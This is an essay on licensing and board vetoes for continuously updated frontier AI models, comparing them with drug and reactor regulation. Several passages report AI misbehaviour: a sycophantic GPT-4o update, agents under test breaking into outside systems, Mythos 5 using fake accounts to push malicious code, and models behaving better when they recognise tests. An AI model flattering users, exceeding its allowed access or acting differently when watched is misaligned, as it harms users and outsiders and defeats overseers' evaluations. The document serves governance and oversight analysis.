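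Staged licensing depends on tests that can measure the risk. Drug reviewers know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and they can count the cases. Carpenter (2024), in an earlier draft of the same argument titled *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set a stricter requirement that the harms be countable and have known probabilities. AI is far from meeting that requirement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Even tests of ability can become less informative as models improve. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research have saturated, meaning that the models score too high for the tests to distinguish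 a strong model from a stronger one.

The regulator must know that testing is taking place. The FDA learns of a drug trial before it begins, but an AI developer can test a model without telling anyone. Outsiders got much better access in 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR's readers therefore have to take much of its reasoning on trust, whereas a regulator could read such evidence in confidence, as the FDA reads trade secrets.

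Staged licensing also requires that development be hard to hide. A reactor is almost impossible to build in secret, and a company that sells a drug in secret has to avoid doctors, pharmacists and insurers. A large AI training run is visible because it needs so many computers, but the developer can keep the finished model secret. In August, Anthropic revealed that its staff "heavily used" an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

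The last condition is an industry that a regulator can manage. It helps that few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But drug regulators also get a lot of help from doctors who decide who receives a drug, insurers who refuse to pay for unapproved drugs, and courts with long experience with lawsuits by injured patients. AI has only the beginnings of such institutions. Cheaper training could bring in many smaller developers, as DeepSeek's V3 suggested.

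| Condition | Drugs | Reactors | Frontier AI in 2026 | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | One molecule | One plant on one site | Several parts that change separately | Neither |
| Identifiable firms | Yes | Yes | Leading developers, but not everyone who modifies their models | Both, for the leaders |
| Tests that measure the risk | Trials in thousands of people | Calculations from physics and known failure rates | Many tests, but no agreed measure of catastrophic risk | Neither |
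| Visible testing | FDA knows of trials in advance | Inspectors watch tests | Depends mostly on what developers share | Neither |
| Visible development | Hard to hide | Almost impossible to hide | Training is hard to hide, a finished model is easy | Reactor, until training ends |
| Manageable industry | Many firms, but doctors and insurers help | Few firms | Few leading firms, little outside help | Reactor |

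During training, a frontier model is like a reactor because it is an expensive project in a few large buildings. After release, it reaches the public more like a drug, although people don't need a prescription to use it. But it differs from both in what the product is and what a test result means, which are the two things that matter most for a license.

Carpenter and Ezell name two main obstacles. One is enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on what companies do. The other, which they think may be more important, is the lack of well-established warning signs of catastrophe.

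Licensing AI may still be possible, because regulators can create some of the conditions it now lacks. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but gave it no veto over new ones. The veto came in 1938, and the standards for approval rose as pharmacology and statistics improved. Europe had weaker drug standards for a long time, but it moved toward the American ones rather than the reverse. AI regulators might learn in the same way from reporting rules and incident reports.

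Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from. The 1937 elixir killed more than 100 people and led to a better law, but if the first serious AI failure is a catastrophe, there may not be much chance to improve the rules afterward.

### The product does not hold still

An AI product has at least four parts. The weights come from training. The instructions, often called a system prompt, are text that the company gives the model before each conversation. The tools let the model search the web, run programs or remember past conversations. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests or answers. A developer can change any of these parts without changing the others, sometimes within hours.

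OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a review that seems careful can miss a bad change. ChatGPT had used GPT-4o since May 2024, and OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update.

OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. In the kind of training it used, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and highly rated answers become more likely. OpenAI added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably rewarded flattery. The new score also weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might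 have made the model more flattering.

The new version did well in most of OpenAI's standard tests, which cover math, coding and conversation. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched it.

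OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The system people were using had changed three times in less than a week.

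About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, whereas a large drug trial has a few thousand patients. OpenAI called the launch a mistake, concluded that no launch is "small", and promised that problems with a model's behavior could block future launches even when the measurements look good.

A regulator probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's update if it had let the company decide which changes needed approval. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, much as the owner of San Onofre believed that its new steam generators raised no new danger. A mandatory review might have missed the problem too, because the reviewers would have seen the same good results. The only real warning was the testers' unease, and a regulator that must give written reasons would find it hard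 to refuse a product on that basis. A board committee, by contrast, can delay a launch for a week because experienced staff are uneasy.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone changing the model. According to the blog post on Anthropic's risk report, the company disclosed that a classifier had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. If a license had required that classifier to work, the company could have been out of compliance for most of a year without knowing.

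### Why a hosted model is easier to withdraw

OpenAI restored the old model in about a day, while the FDA needed four years to get Makena off the market after the drug's trial had failed. The difference comes partly from the law and partly from the product. Pills sit in pharmacies and bathroom cabinets, and doctors must operate to remove a faulty heart implant. A hosted model runs only on the developer's computers, so replacing it there replaces it for everyone. The developer can also keep an exact copy of the old version, whereas a reactor's owner has no copy of the steam generators it has cut out.

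This advantage makes it less dangerous to approve a hosted model on incomplete evidence. It also means a regulator shouldn't require prior approval for every change. If OpenAI had needed permission to alter its instructions that Sunday night, more people would have used the bad version. For the same reason, drug companies can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the new label.

But fast withdrawal only helps once somebody notices the problem. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations, so OpenAI heard about it within days. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to a few patients might stay in use for months before anyone noticed.

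A developer can no longer withdraw a model quickly once it publishes the weights, because people can run copies on their own computers. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the flawed one or add a new safeguard to it. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version of GPT-4o on April 25, restoring the earlier version in ChatGPT the following Monday would not have affected the downloaded copies.

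Outsiders who examine published weights may find faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about, but by then the developer can no longer fix every copy. This is a good reason to do the most thorough tests before publication.

### Models change faster than regulators review

Anthropic introduced at least four important models in 2026: Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview in April, Fable in June and Opus 5 in the second half of the year. In the first half of the year, it introduced about one every two months.

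The FDA aims to review a new drug in six to ten months. If a regulator had accepted an application for Opus 4.6 in February, a six-month review would have ended in August, when Anthropic already had at least two newer models, and a ten-month review in December. If the company applied every two months and each review took ten months, it would have five models under review at once.

Reactor reviews take longer still. TerraPower waited nearly two years for its construction permit in Wyoming. Even under the 18-month limit the president set in 2025, a decision on Opus 4.6 would not have been due until August 2027.

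Other developers are no slower. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, though people couldn't use Carbon yet.

Specialists in AI can fall behind too. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on July 15. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR was not acting as a regulator, and the first month after July 15 passed before Anthropic published its own report. Still, if crossing that threshold had required the company to stop, the warning would have come nearly four months late.

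An AI review doesn't have to take as long as a drug review. A drug company can't speed up a two-year trial by hiring more staff, because patients have to be followed for the full two years. AI testers can run thousands of copies of a model at the same time. They can also start testing during training, as reactor reviewers start during construction.

Some recent reviews have been quick enough. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was dated February 11, and METR (2026) finished reviewing it by March 12. That is 29 days, about as long as the FDA's waiting period before a human trial. METR also published a summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests on June 26, before the model's general launch in July.

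A regulator could save more time by reserving long reviews for the largest steps. Anthropic considered Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. That is the company's own judgment, and the GPT-4o update shows how badly a developer can misjudge whether a change is small. A short outside check of every release, with a longer one if the results are surprising, would be safer than no check.

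Shorter reviews may reduce safety. Benson found that reactors with longer operating-license reviews had fewer incident reports, though the reason is uncertain. But if a developer replaces a model after two months, a ten-month review would mostly produce information about an old product. A developer legally required to wait for each decision would face strong pressure to release fewer but larger updates, which might be harder to review and more dangerous when they go wrong.

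### Harm can come before release

An unreleased drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone can steal an unreleased AI model and use it. In October, according to Mowshowitz, hired testers got into Anthropic's staff messaging system, Slack, through flaws in other companies' software. A company's internal messages could help a thief look for a model's weights, though access to the messages is not the same as getting the weights.

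Internal use is another source of early harm. Anthropic's researchers were using the unreleased Model 2 to write software, produce training data for other models and automate engineering. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's own review before internal deployment, so some kind of check exists. But the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that another Anthropic policy, its "frontier compliance framework", contains no binding rules on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the policy as necessary for flexibility.

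Even testing an AI model can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system, leaving it online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines another incident, in July, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

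The AISI's tests of Mythos 5 had a similar result. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Early drug trials can kill people too, as the fialuridine trial did. But doctors were watching those patients, and the patients had agreed to take part, which the software developer had not.

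These cases are a strong argument against a single gate at release, but a weaker one against staged licensing, which could require approval before risky tests, as the FDA does before the first human dose. Reviewers could start by asking whether the test system is connected to the internet, who can shut it down, and whether somebody has checked the connection instead of relying on what the instructions tell the model. The AISI had deliberately given its test agents internet access, as was its standard practice, but has since stopped.

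AI testing also leaves much better records than a drug trial. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It missed a set of tests that had also been online, and did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

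An AI developer can search records of its models' past activity for misbehavior it missed, but a drug company can't review every hour of its patients' lives for missed symptoms. Anthropic relied on its own model to do this search, so an outside reviewer should repeat at least part of it with a different tool.

### What test results can and cannot predict

AI testers can collect far more data than drug companies. A trial of 1,500 patients can only rule out risks above about 1 in 500. If a developer runs 3 million test conversations and none goes badly wrong, the same calculation rules out risks above about 1 in a million.

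A small risk per request can still produce many failures when a system has many users. If 500 million people each make one request a week, a risk of 1 in a million per request means about 500 failures a week. That rate would be excellent for bad travel advice but too high for help with a biological weapon.

A much larger problem is that the calculation also assumes the tests resemble real use. An attacker may try thousands of requests to find the one that works, whereas liver failure caused by a drug involves no such search. Users will also put the model into situations that no tester thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

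Researchers can estimate how often a drug kills by giving it to 3,000 patients and counting the deaths. They can't run a similar trial for the worst outcomes of AI, because there is only one world in which to release a model.

Reactor engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and so does an independent backup, both should fail together about once in a million. Nobody can divide an AI model's weights into parts with known failure rates. Two safeguards around the model may also not be independent, for instance because the same trick fools both.

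A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognizes 95 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them. The testers will see it misbehave in only 1 of every 2,000 tests. Running a million more tests of the same kind would make their estimate very precise, but it would still be 20 times too low.

Models' awareness of being tested already affects real assessments. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report in March was that this awareness might have weakened the results. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes, and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities. The AISI and Anthropic also disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in security tests because of better training or because they had realized they were being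 tested. A regulator would need to know which, because only better training would make the models safer in use.

A METR review from October 2026 shows how weak the current evidence for granting a license would be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

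The review was also limited, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report and METR called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public one made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

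The verdict was reassuring mainly because the model was not capable enough to do great harm, which is a poor basis for approval. Evidence that a drug is safe stays useful for as long as the company makes the same drug, but this reason for thinking a model safe may no longer hold once the developer builds a more capable one. The regulator would then have to rely on the safeguards and the training, which the reviewers found to be the weakest parts of the case. In May, METR (2026) had similarly judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

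AI testers have some advantages over drug researchers. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault found in one copy is probably in all of them, whereas drug reviewers have to worry about bad batches and patients whose bodies react differently. Copies can still differ in the quality of their answers because of the software that runs them. In September 2025 Anthropic traced weeks of worse answers from Claude to three faults in that software. But testers can check the software too, and they can repeat an old test on a new version at little cost.

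Before relying on a developer's test results, an AI regulator could plant faults in a model and see whether the developer's testers find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and did not have its weights or training data, failed. One exercise with a planted fault doesn't prove that the same methods would find a natural one, but it gives a regulator good reason to demand more than chat access.

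For now, a regulator can learn much more from a bad test result than from a good one. If a model breaks into a real company's computers during a test, it can clearly do so, whether or not it detected the test. If it behaves well in a million tests, it may be safe, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions. A law that requires developers to prove that catastrophe is very unlikely would therefore demand evidence that current tests can't provide for highly capable models. The regulator would have to refuse all of them or accept weaker evidence. A rule that stops a model after specified bad results is easier to apply, but it would miss dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

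## Writing a veto for a model that is updated continuously

Whoever writes a veto over a model that changes every few days must decide in advance which changes need review and what happens while the reviewers work. The steps below are in the order a drafter needs to settle them. They suit either a law or a company's board rules, and the deadlines are only suggestions.

### Defining the approved system

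The approval should cover a whole system, because a model's name doesn't identify the system it runs in. It should list the weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and people who have access. It should also cap the computation the model may use on each request, since many models give better answers when they use more. For example, a committee might approve one weights file with one set of instructions, read-only access to the company's code, a particular classifier for dangerous requests, and 300 named employees as users.

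The company can record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector with access to the servers can then check whether the running copy is the approved one.

The list should include any other models the system can call. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about making biological threats, and a much weaker model that has it. The two models could be dangerous together even though each might pass a review alone.

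Models that keep learning in use would be harder to define. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the idea of a model as a single artifact could become outdated if developers adjust the weights constantly. In that case, the reviewer could approve a starting version and a learning procedure, and require the developer to save and test a copy of the model every day.

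Vague definitions postpone the decision about which updates need a new assessment. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in a model's deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This is nearly circular, because the developer needs the definition to know whether an assessment is necessary. The bill gives an official 180 days to write proper criteria.

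### Acceptance criteria and the burden of proof

The developer and the reviewer should agree on the acceptance criteria before training, as the NRC and reactor builders do under a combined license. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes a scheme in which developers must make a safety case for releasing a model before they start developing it. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has no test results before training, but it can commit to the tests it will run and the results that would stop the project.

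A usable criterion specifies the test, how much effort the testers will put in, what result counts as failure, and what happens if the model fails. For instance, if five experts with 40 hours each can get the model to produce a working attack on a current web browser, the company is not allowed to give outsiders access to the model.

The dispute over Fable shows what happens without such a criterion. The government objected to a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments." The two sides began working on a common way to evaluate jailbreaks only after the model was offline.

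The FRONTIER Act calls for judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is a reasonable aim, but it would be a poor standard for approval because a company that expects its model to help cure cancer could use it to justify almost any risk.

A company should be free to tighten a criterion at any time, but it should be able to loosen one only with the reviewer's agreement and before anyone has seen results from the relevant test. If a test becomes so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models, the reviewer should choose its replacement.

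When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Before approval, the developer should have to show that its system meets every criterion, but not that a catastrophe is very unlikely, since current tests can't establish that for the most capable models. To stop a system already in use, the reviewer should have to produce some evidence, such as one serious failure that testers can repeat. The developer would then have to show that it had fixed the problem.

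A law can limit the reviewer's discretion further. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes an option under which an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the risk. This would make political abuse harder, but officials who found a danger the evaluators had missed would have to persuade someone else to report it.

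Good drafting reduces disputed judgments but can't eliminate them. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks such judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public risks of their own work.

### Defaults and deadlines

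The developer should have to wait for the reviewer's answer before any step that would be hard to undo. This applies to the first internal use of a new model, its use to build a successor, its general release and, above all, the publication of its weights. The reviewer's silence can count as permission for a routine update that the developer could reverse within an hour.

The rule for starting training is harder to choose because the reviewer has so little evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let the run begin after 30 days without an objection if an inspector has already approved the data center's security.

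The review clock should start when the application is complete and pause while the company answers questions, so that the company can't use up the time by answering slowly. If the reviewer misses a deadline at a gate where the system must wait, the case should go to a named senior official, who has five days to decide and must explain the delay.

Some delays slow AI development much more than others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two delays that Anthropic has imposed on itself. The company put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and said it would wait longer if necessary. It will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

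Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though that may be slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but it makes sense that postponing a training run has a smaller effect than the wait, since the company's researchers can keep working during the postponement.

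A drafter who wants to slow development should therefore put the wait between finishing a model and using it for research. A delay before training can still improve security, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Amodei would let a qualified agency substantially lengthen the proposed 60-to-90-day wait, bringing it closer to a veto.

### Change classes for AI

An update's class should depend on its possible effects, regardless of its size. One line in a settings file can give a model permission to send email or spend money.

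| Class | Examples | When the change takes effect | If the reviewer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Spelling corrections in the instructions, extra server capacity | At once, with an entry in the log | It stays |
| Notice | Retraining within an agreed plan, a new read-only tool | After 3 days | It goes ahead |
| Prior approval | Other retraining, a tool that can act on outside systems, weaker safeguards, wider access | After approval, normally within 10 days | It waits |
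| Urgent fix | A stricter filter, removal of a tool, return to an approved version | At once, with a report within 24 hours | It stays, but a review must follow within 7 days |

The notice class borrows from the FDA's predetermined change control plans. An update that fails its agreed tests moves to prior approval.

Anthropic proposes a test that could help define the prior-approval class. A developer would have to publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, when a generally available model was materially more capable than any the developer had deployed before. The developer would also have to publish one if the model's safeguards were materially weaker than those on an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

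The first half of that test compares each model with those the developer has already deployed, so if every version is only slightly better than the last, none may ever count as materially more capable. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes automatic approval for applications that are substantially similar to existing licenses and involve no significant increase in ability. If each approved version became the basis for the next comparison, a long series of small steps could also pass without review under this proposal.

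The developer can propose a class, but the reviewer should be able to move an update to a stricter one, and doubtful cases should start in the stricter class. The staff who made OpenAI's flattering update thought it was subtle. In *Certified Safe*, small changes to an existing model might not go before the agency's expert board. That is sensible if someone outside the project confirms that the changes are small.

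The urgent class should include only changes that remove something or restore an approved version. If a repair needs new training or a new tool, the developer can switch off the faulty function while the repair goes through the ordinary process. Without this limit, a developer could call a new feature an urgent safety improvement.

### Holds, earlier versions and records

Someone must be able to stop a system at any hour. The rules should name that person and list the grounds for a hold. The hold should expire after 14 days unless the full committee, or a court if the veto is set by law, confirms it in writing. Anthropic suggests similar emergency measures that would lapse if a court did not uphold them in time.

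The Center for American Progress, a policy group, wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. Congress would struggle to act within two weeks, so an override would be more useful against a long ban or repeated misuse of the power.

The developer should keep the last approved system, including its instructions and safeguards, ready to run and practice switching back to it every few months. If the old version has the same flaw, the developer will have to restrict access instead. Switching back also doesn't undo changes the new version made to the company's code, so the hold should cover those changes until someone has checked them.

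Finally, the developer needs a log of each version's hash, class, all test results, the decision and the time of first use. The log should include failed tests that the developer later repeated. The developer can make the log hard to rewrite by sending a hash of it to an outside organization every day.

The FRONTIER Act has useful rules on audits. An auditor would see unredacted records and could not accept payment that depends on the findings. The developer would have to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

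These audits would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Khan objects to a similar rule in OpenAI's blueprint because such an audit doesn't show whether the developer's public reports are complete or whether its redactions are justified. Khan proposes filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and naming somebody to settle disputes over redactions.

### Extra rules for a board committee

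The September accord already requires each company to have a board committee that evaluates auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Before the committee can veto a model, the company has to give it further powers.

Any single committee member should be able to call a review, as should the head of safety and any outside evaluator who works inside the company. The call should pause the change until the committee meets, which should happen within three days. If a review required a majority vote, members might have to persuade their colleagues before they had seen the evidence.

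After the committee refuses approval, management should be able to present new evidence but not overrule the decision. Letting the full board overrule the committee is dangerous if the chief executive dominates the board. The board could still rewrite the committee's rules, so any change that weakens them should take effect only after 90 days and should not apply to a model already under review.

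Committee members should serve fixed terms. The board should remove them early only for misconduct or inability to serve, publish its reasons, and never remove anyone while a decision is pending. These protections are stronger in the corporate charter, which American directors generally can't amend without a shareholder vote. But shareholders can usually replace the directors, so an agreement with outside officials, like OpenAI's, gives stronger protection.

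Money already spent should not affect the decision. If two models offer the same future income and pose the same danger, the committee should treat them the same, even if one cost $1 billion to train and the other $10 million. The committee's papers should leave out past spending. Members will still know roughly what the model cost, so Justice Douglas's 1961 warning about the momentum of a large investment applies to them too.

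Other rules would help more. The committee should study the test results before it sees any sales forecast. The company should not announce a launch date or sign contracts that depend on approval, since it would then lose more if the committee refused. Members should receive a fixed fee instead of shares. The committee should also be able to grant a narrower permission, such as use by 50 trained employees, so that refusing a full launch doesn't have to mean losing the whole investment.

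### Forty updates in six months

Suppose a developer completes one large training run and then makes 40 updates within six months. The review before training takes 100 hours of work and causes no delay, because the company is still preparing its data center. The review before internal use takes 400 hours of work over 21 days, and the one before general release takes 100 hours over 7 days. The next table adds the updates, with invented figures for each class of update.

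| Decision | Number | Hours each | Total hours | Days each waits | Total days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large training run | 1 | 600 | 600 | 28 | 28 |
| Prior approval | 5 | 120 | 600 | 10 | 50 |
| Notice | 15 | 12 | 180 | 3 | 45 |
| Urgent fix | 4 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Record only | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **41** | | **1,436** | | **123** |

The updates wait a total of 95 days, an average of about 2.4 days each. Several updates can wait at once, and the engineers can work on the next ones in the meantime, so development doesn't stop for 95 days.

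A reviewer who spends 35 hours a week on this work has 910 hours in six months, so two people could handle the total. But the committee has to finish the 400-hour review in three weeks, which takes four people. If it hires for the average workload, it will miss this deadline, which is its most important.

If all 40 updates needed prior approval, they would wait a total of 400 days and take 4,800 hours to review, but four reviewers have only 3,640. The backlog would grow until the committee started approving updates without reading them properly or the developer stopped making them. If every update were in the record-only class, the committee would need just 40 hours, so a busy committee may be tempted to use that class too often.

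Suppose each update raises the model's score on a test of dangerous ability by 1.5 percent. A rule that allows increases of up to 5 percent per update would permit every one of them. But the increases compound, so after 40 updates the score would be about 81 percent higher (1.015^40 ≈ 1.81).

Testers might not notice a single increase. If the model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, a 1.5 percent rise adds only 0.75 percentage points to its score. If each test uses fresh questions, two results would typically differ by about 2.2 points by chance alone.

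The rule should instead compare each update's score with that of the last version to have a full review. With a limit of 10 percent, six updates bring the increase to 9.3 percent and the seventh to 11.0 percent, so the seventh has to wait for a full review. By then the difference is about 5.5 points, which is much easier to distinguish from chance.

Each prior approval in the table already includes a full set of dangerous-ability tests, so the limit adds at most five reviews. It adds none if the developer schedules its five larger updates as numbers 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35. With the worst timing, it adds all five, which take a total of 595 hours of work and 50 days of waiting.

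Reviewers could still approve one 11 percent increase after another, and by the thirty-fifth update the score would be 68 percent above its starting value. The criteria set before training should therefore include a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling were 30 percent above the score at first approval, the eighteenth update would cross it.

These limits apply only to abilities that somebody measures, so the developer should also run the full set of tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two months, even if no score has moved much.

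### Signs that a veto has become empty

A committee that has never refused an application or attached a condition may be a formality, or it may have persuaded the company to fix problems before applying. If it has approved all 40 cases, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, by the same calculation used for rare side effects. An assessor should compare first drafts with approved versions, look for withdrawn applications and ask engineers what they changed because they expected a refusal. The assessor could also submit a realistic application with a serious planted fault, if the chair agrees beforehand.

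A committee that writes its criteria after seeing the results is a worse sign. An assessor can check for this by comparing the date on each criterion with the date of the first test run, using copies that the company deposited outside the company. Outsiders can't make this check on the White House's system for vetting models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August officials had no plans to publish it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

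If most changes fall in the lightest class, the company may be making many trivial changes or avoiding review. In the example above, 40 percent are in that class. An assessor should reclassify a random sample of changes without seeing the company's labels. If none of 60 sampled changes was misclassified, the true error rate is probably below 5 percent. The assessor should also look for large updates that the company split into several small ones.

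An assessor can check whether internal use starts before review by comparing the approval date with the date anyone outside the testing team first used the model. The company's access logs should show the date of first use, and computing bills can reveal use that the logs omit. The assessor should also interview engineers privately, since they know which model they were using.

Another warning sign is that the company keeps loosening its own rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the previous two years. An assessor should read every version of the rules in order and check whether changes came just before a model would have failed. The FRONTIER Act would help by making large developers publish their reasons for any important change to their safety frameworks within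 30 days of making it.

### Licensing the developer instead

Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that a government could license either an activity or the organization that carries it out. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating the organization. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug company, by contrast, usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it.

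Some dangers also come from how a developer operates rather than from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or secretly remove an internal safety check. A regulator that examines only finished models could miss all of these.

A rule that applies only to models with dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Spending is easier to measure than ability, and the list of companies that spend that much changes much more slowly than the list of leading models.

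A spending threshold would miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model. A bigger problem is that licensing a developer doesn't settle whether a given model is safe to release. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot never showed that companies with good procedures make safer products. A regulator might also never revoke a license, because shutting down a whole company over one new model could do more harm than good if hospitals and banks depended on its older models.

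The FRONTIER Act would mostly regulate developers. Large developers would have to file a yearly statement to build or run a frontier model, but the statement would cover only their identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for not having one would be $10,000 a day. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed private organization. The organization would report at least every six months and cover internal use, which reviews at release miss.

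Developers could also write and enforce binding rules through a self-regulatory organization, as American stockbrokers do. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes a version in which companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Developers know the technology better than officials do, but they share an interest in weak rules, so the agency would need the power to impose stricter ones.

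Licensing the developer works better for security, record-keeping, staff access and the many small updates that depend on good procedures. It also becomes more attractive as models start to change daily. Separate approval is still better for the first internal use of a much stronger model and for publishing its weights, because even a developer with a good track record can't undo a mistake there.

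The two can work together if the license sets how freely a developer can classify its own updates. A company that twice put a risky change in too light a class could lose the use of the record-only class for six months. In the example above, its 16 record-only updates would then need notice, adding 176 hours of review and 48 days of waiting. The company would notice that burden, but it would not be so drastic that a regulator would hesitate to impose it.
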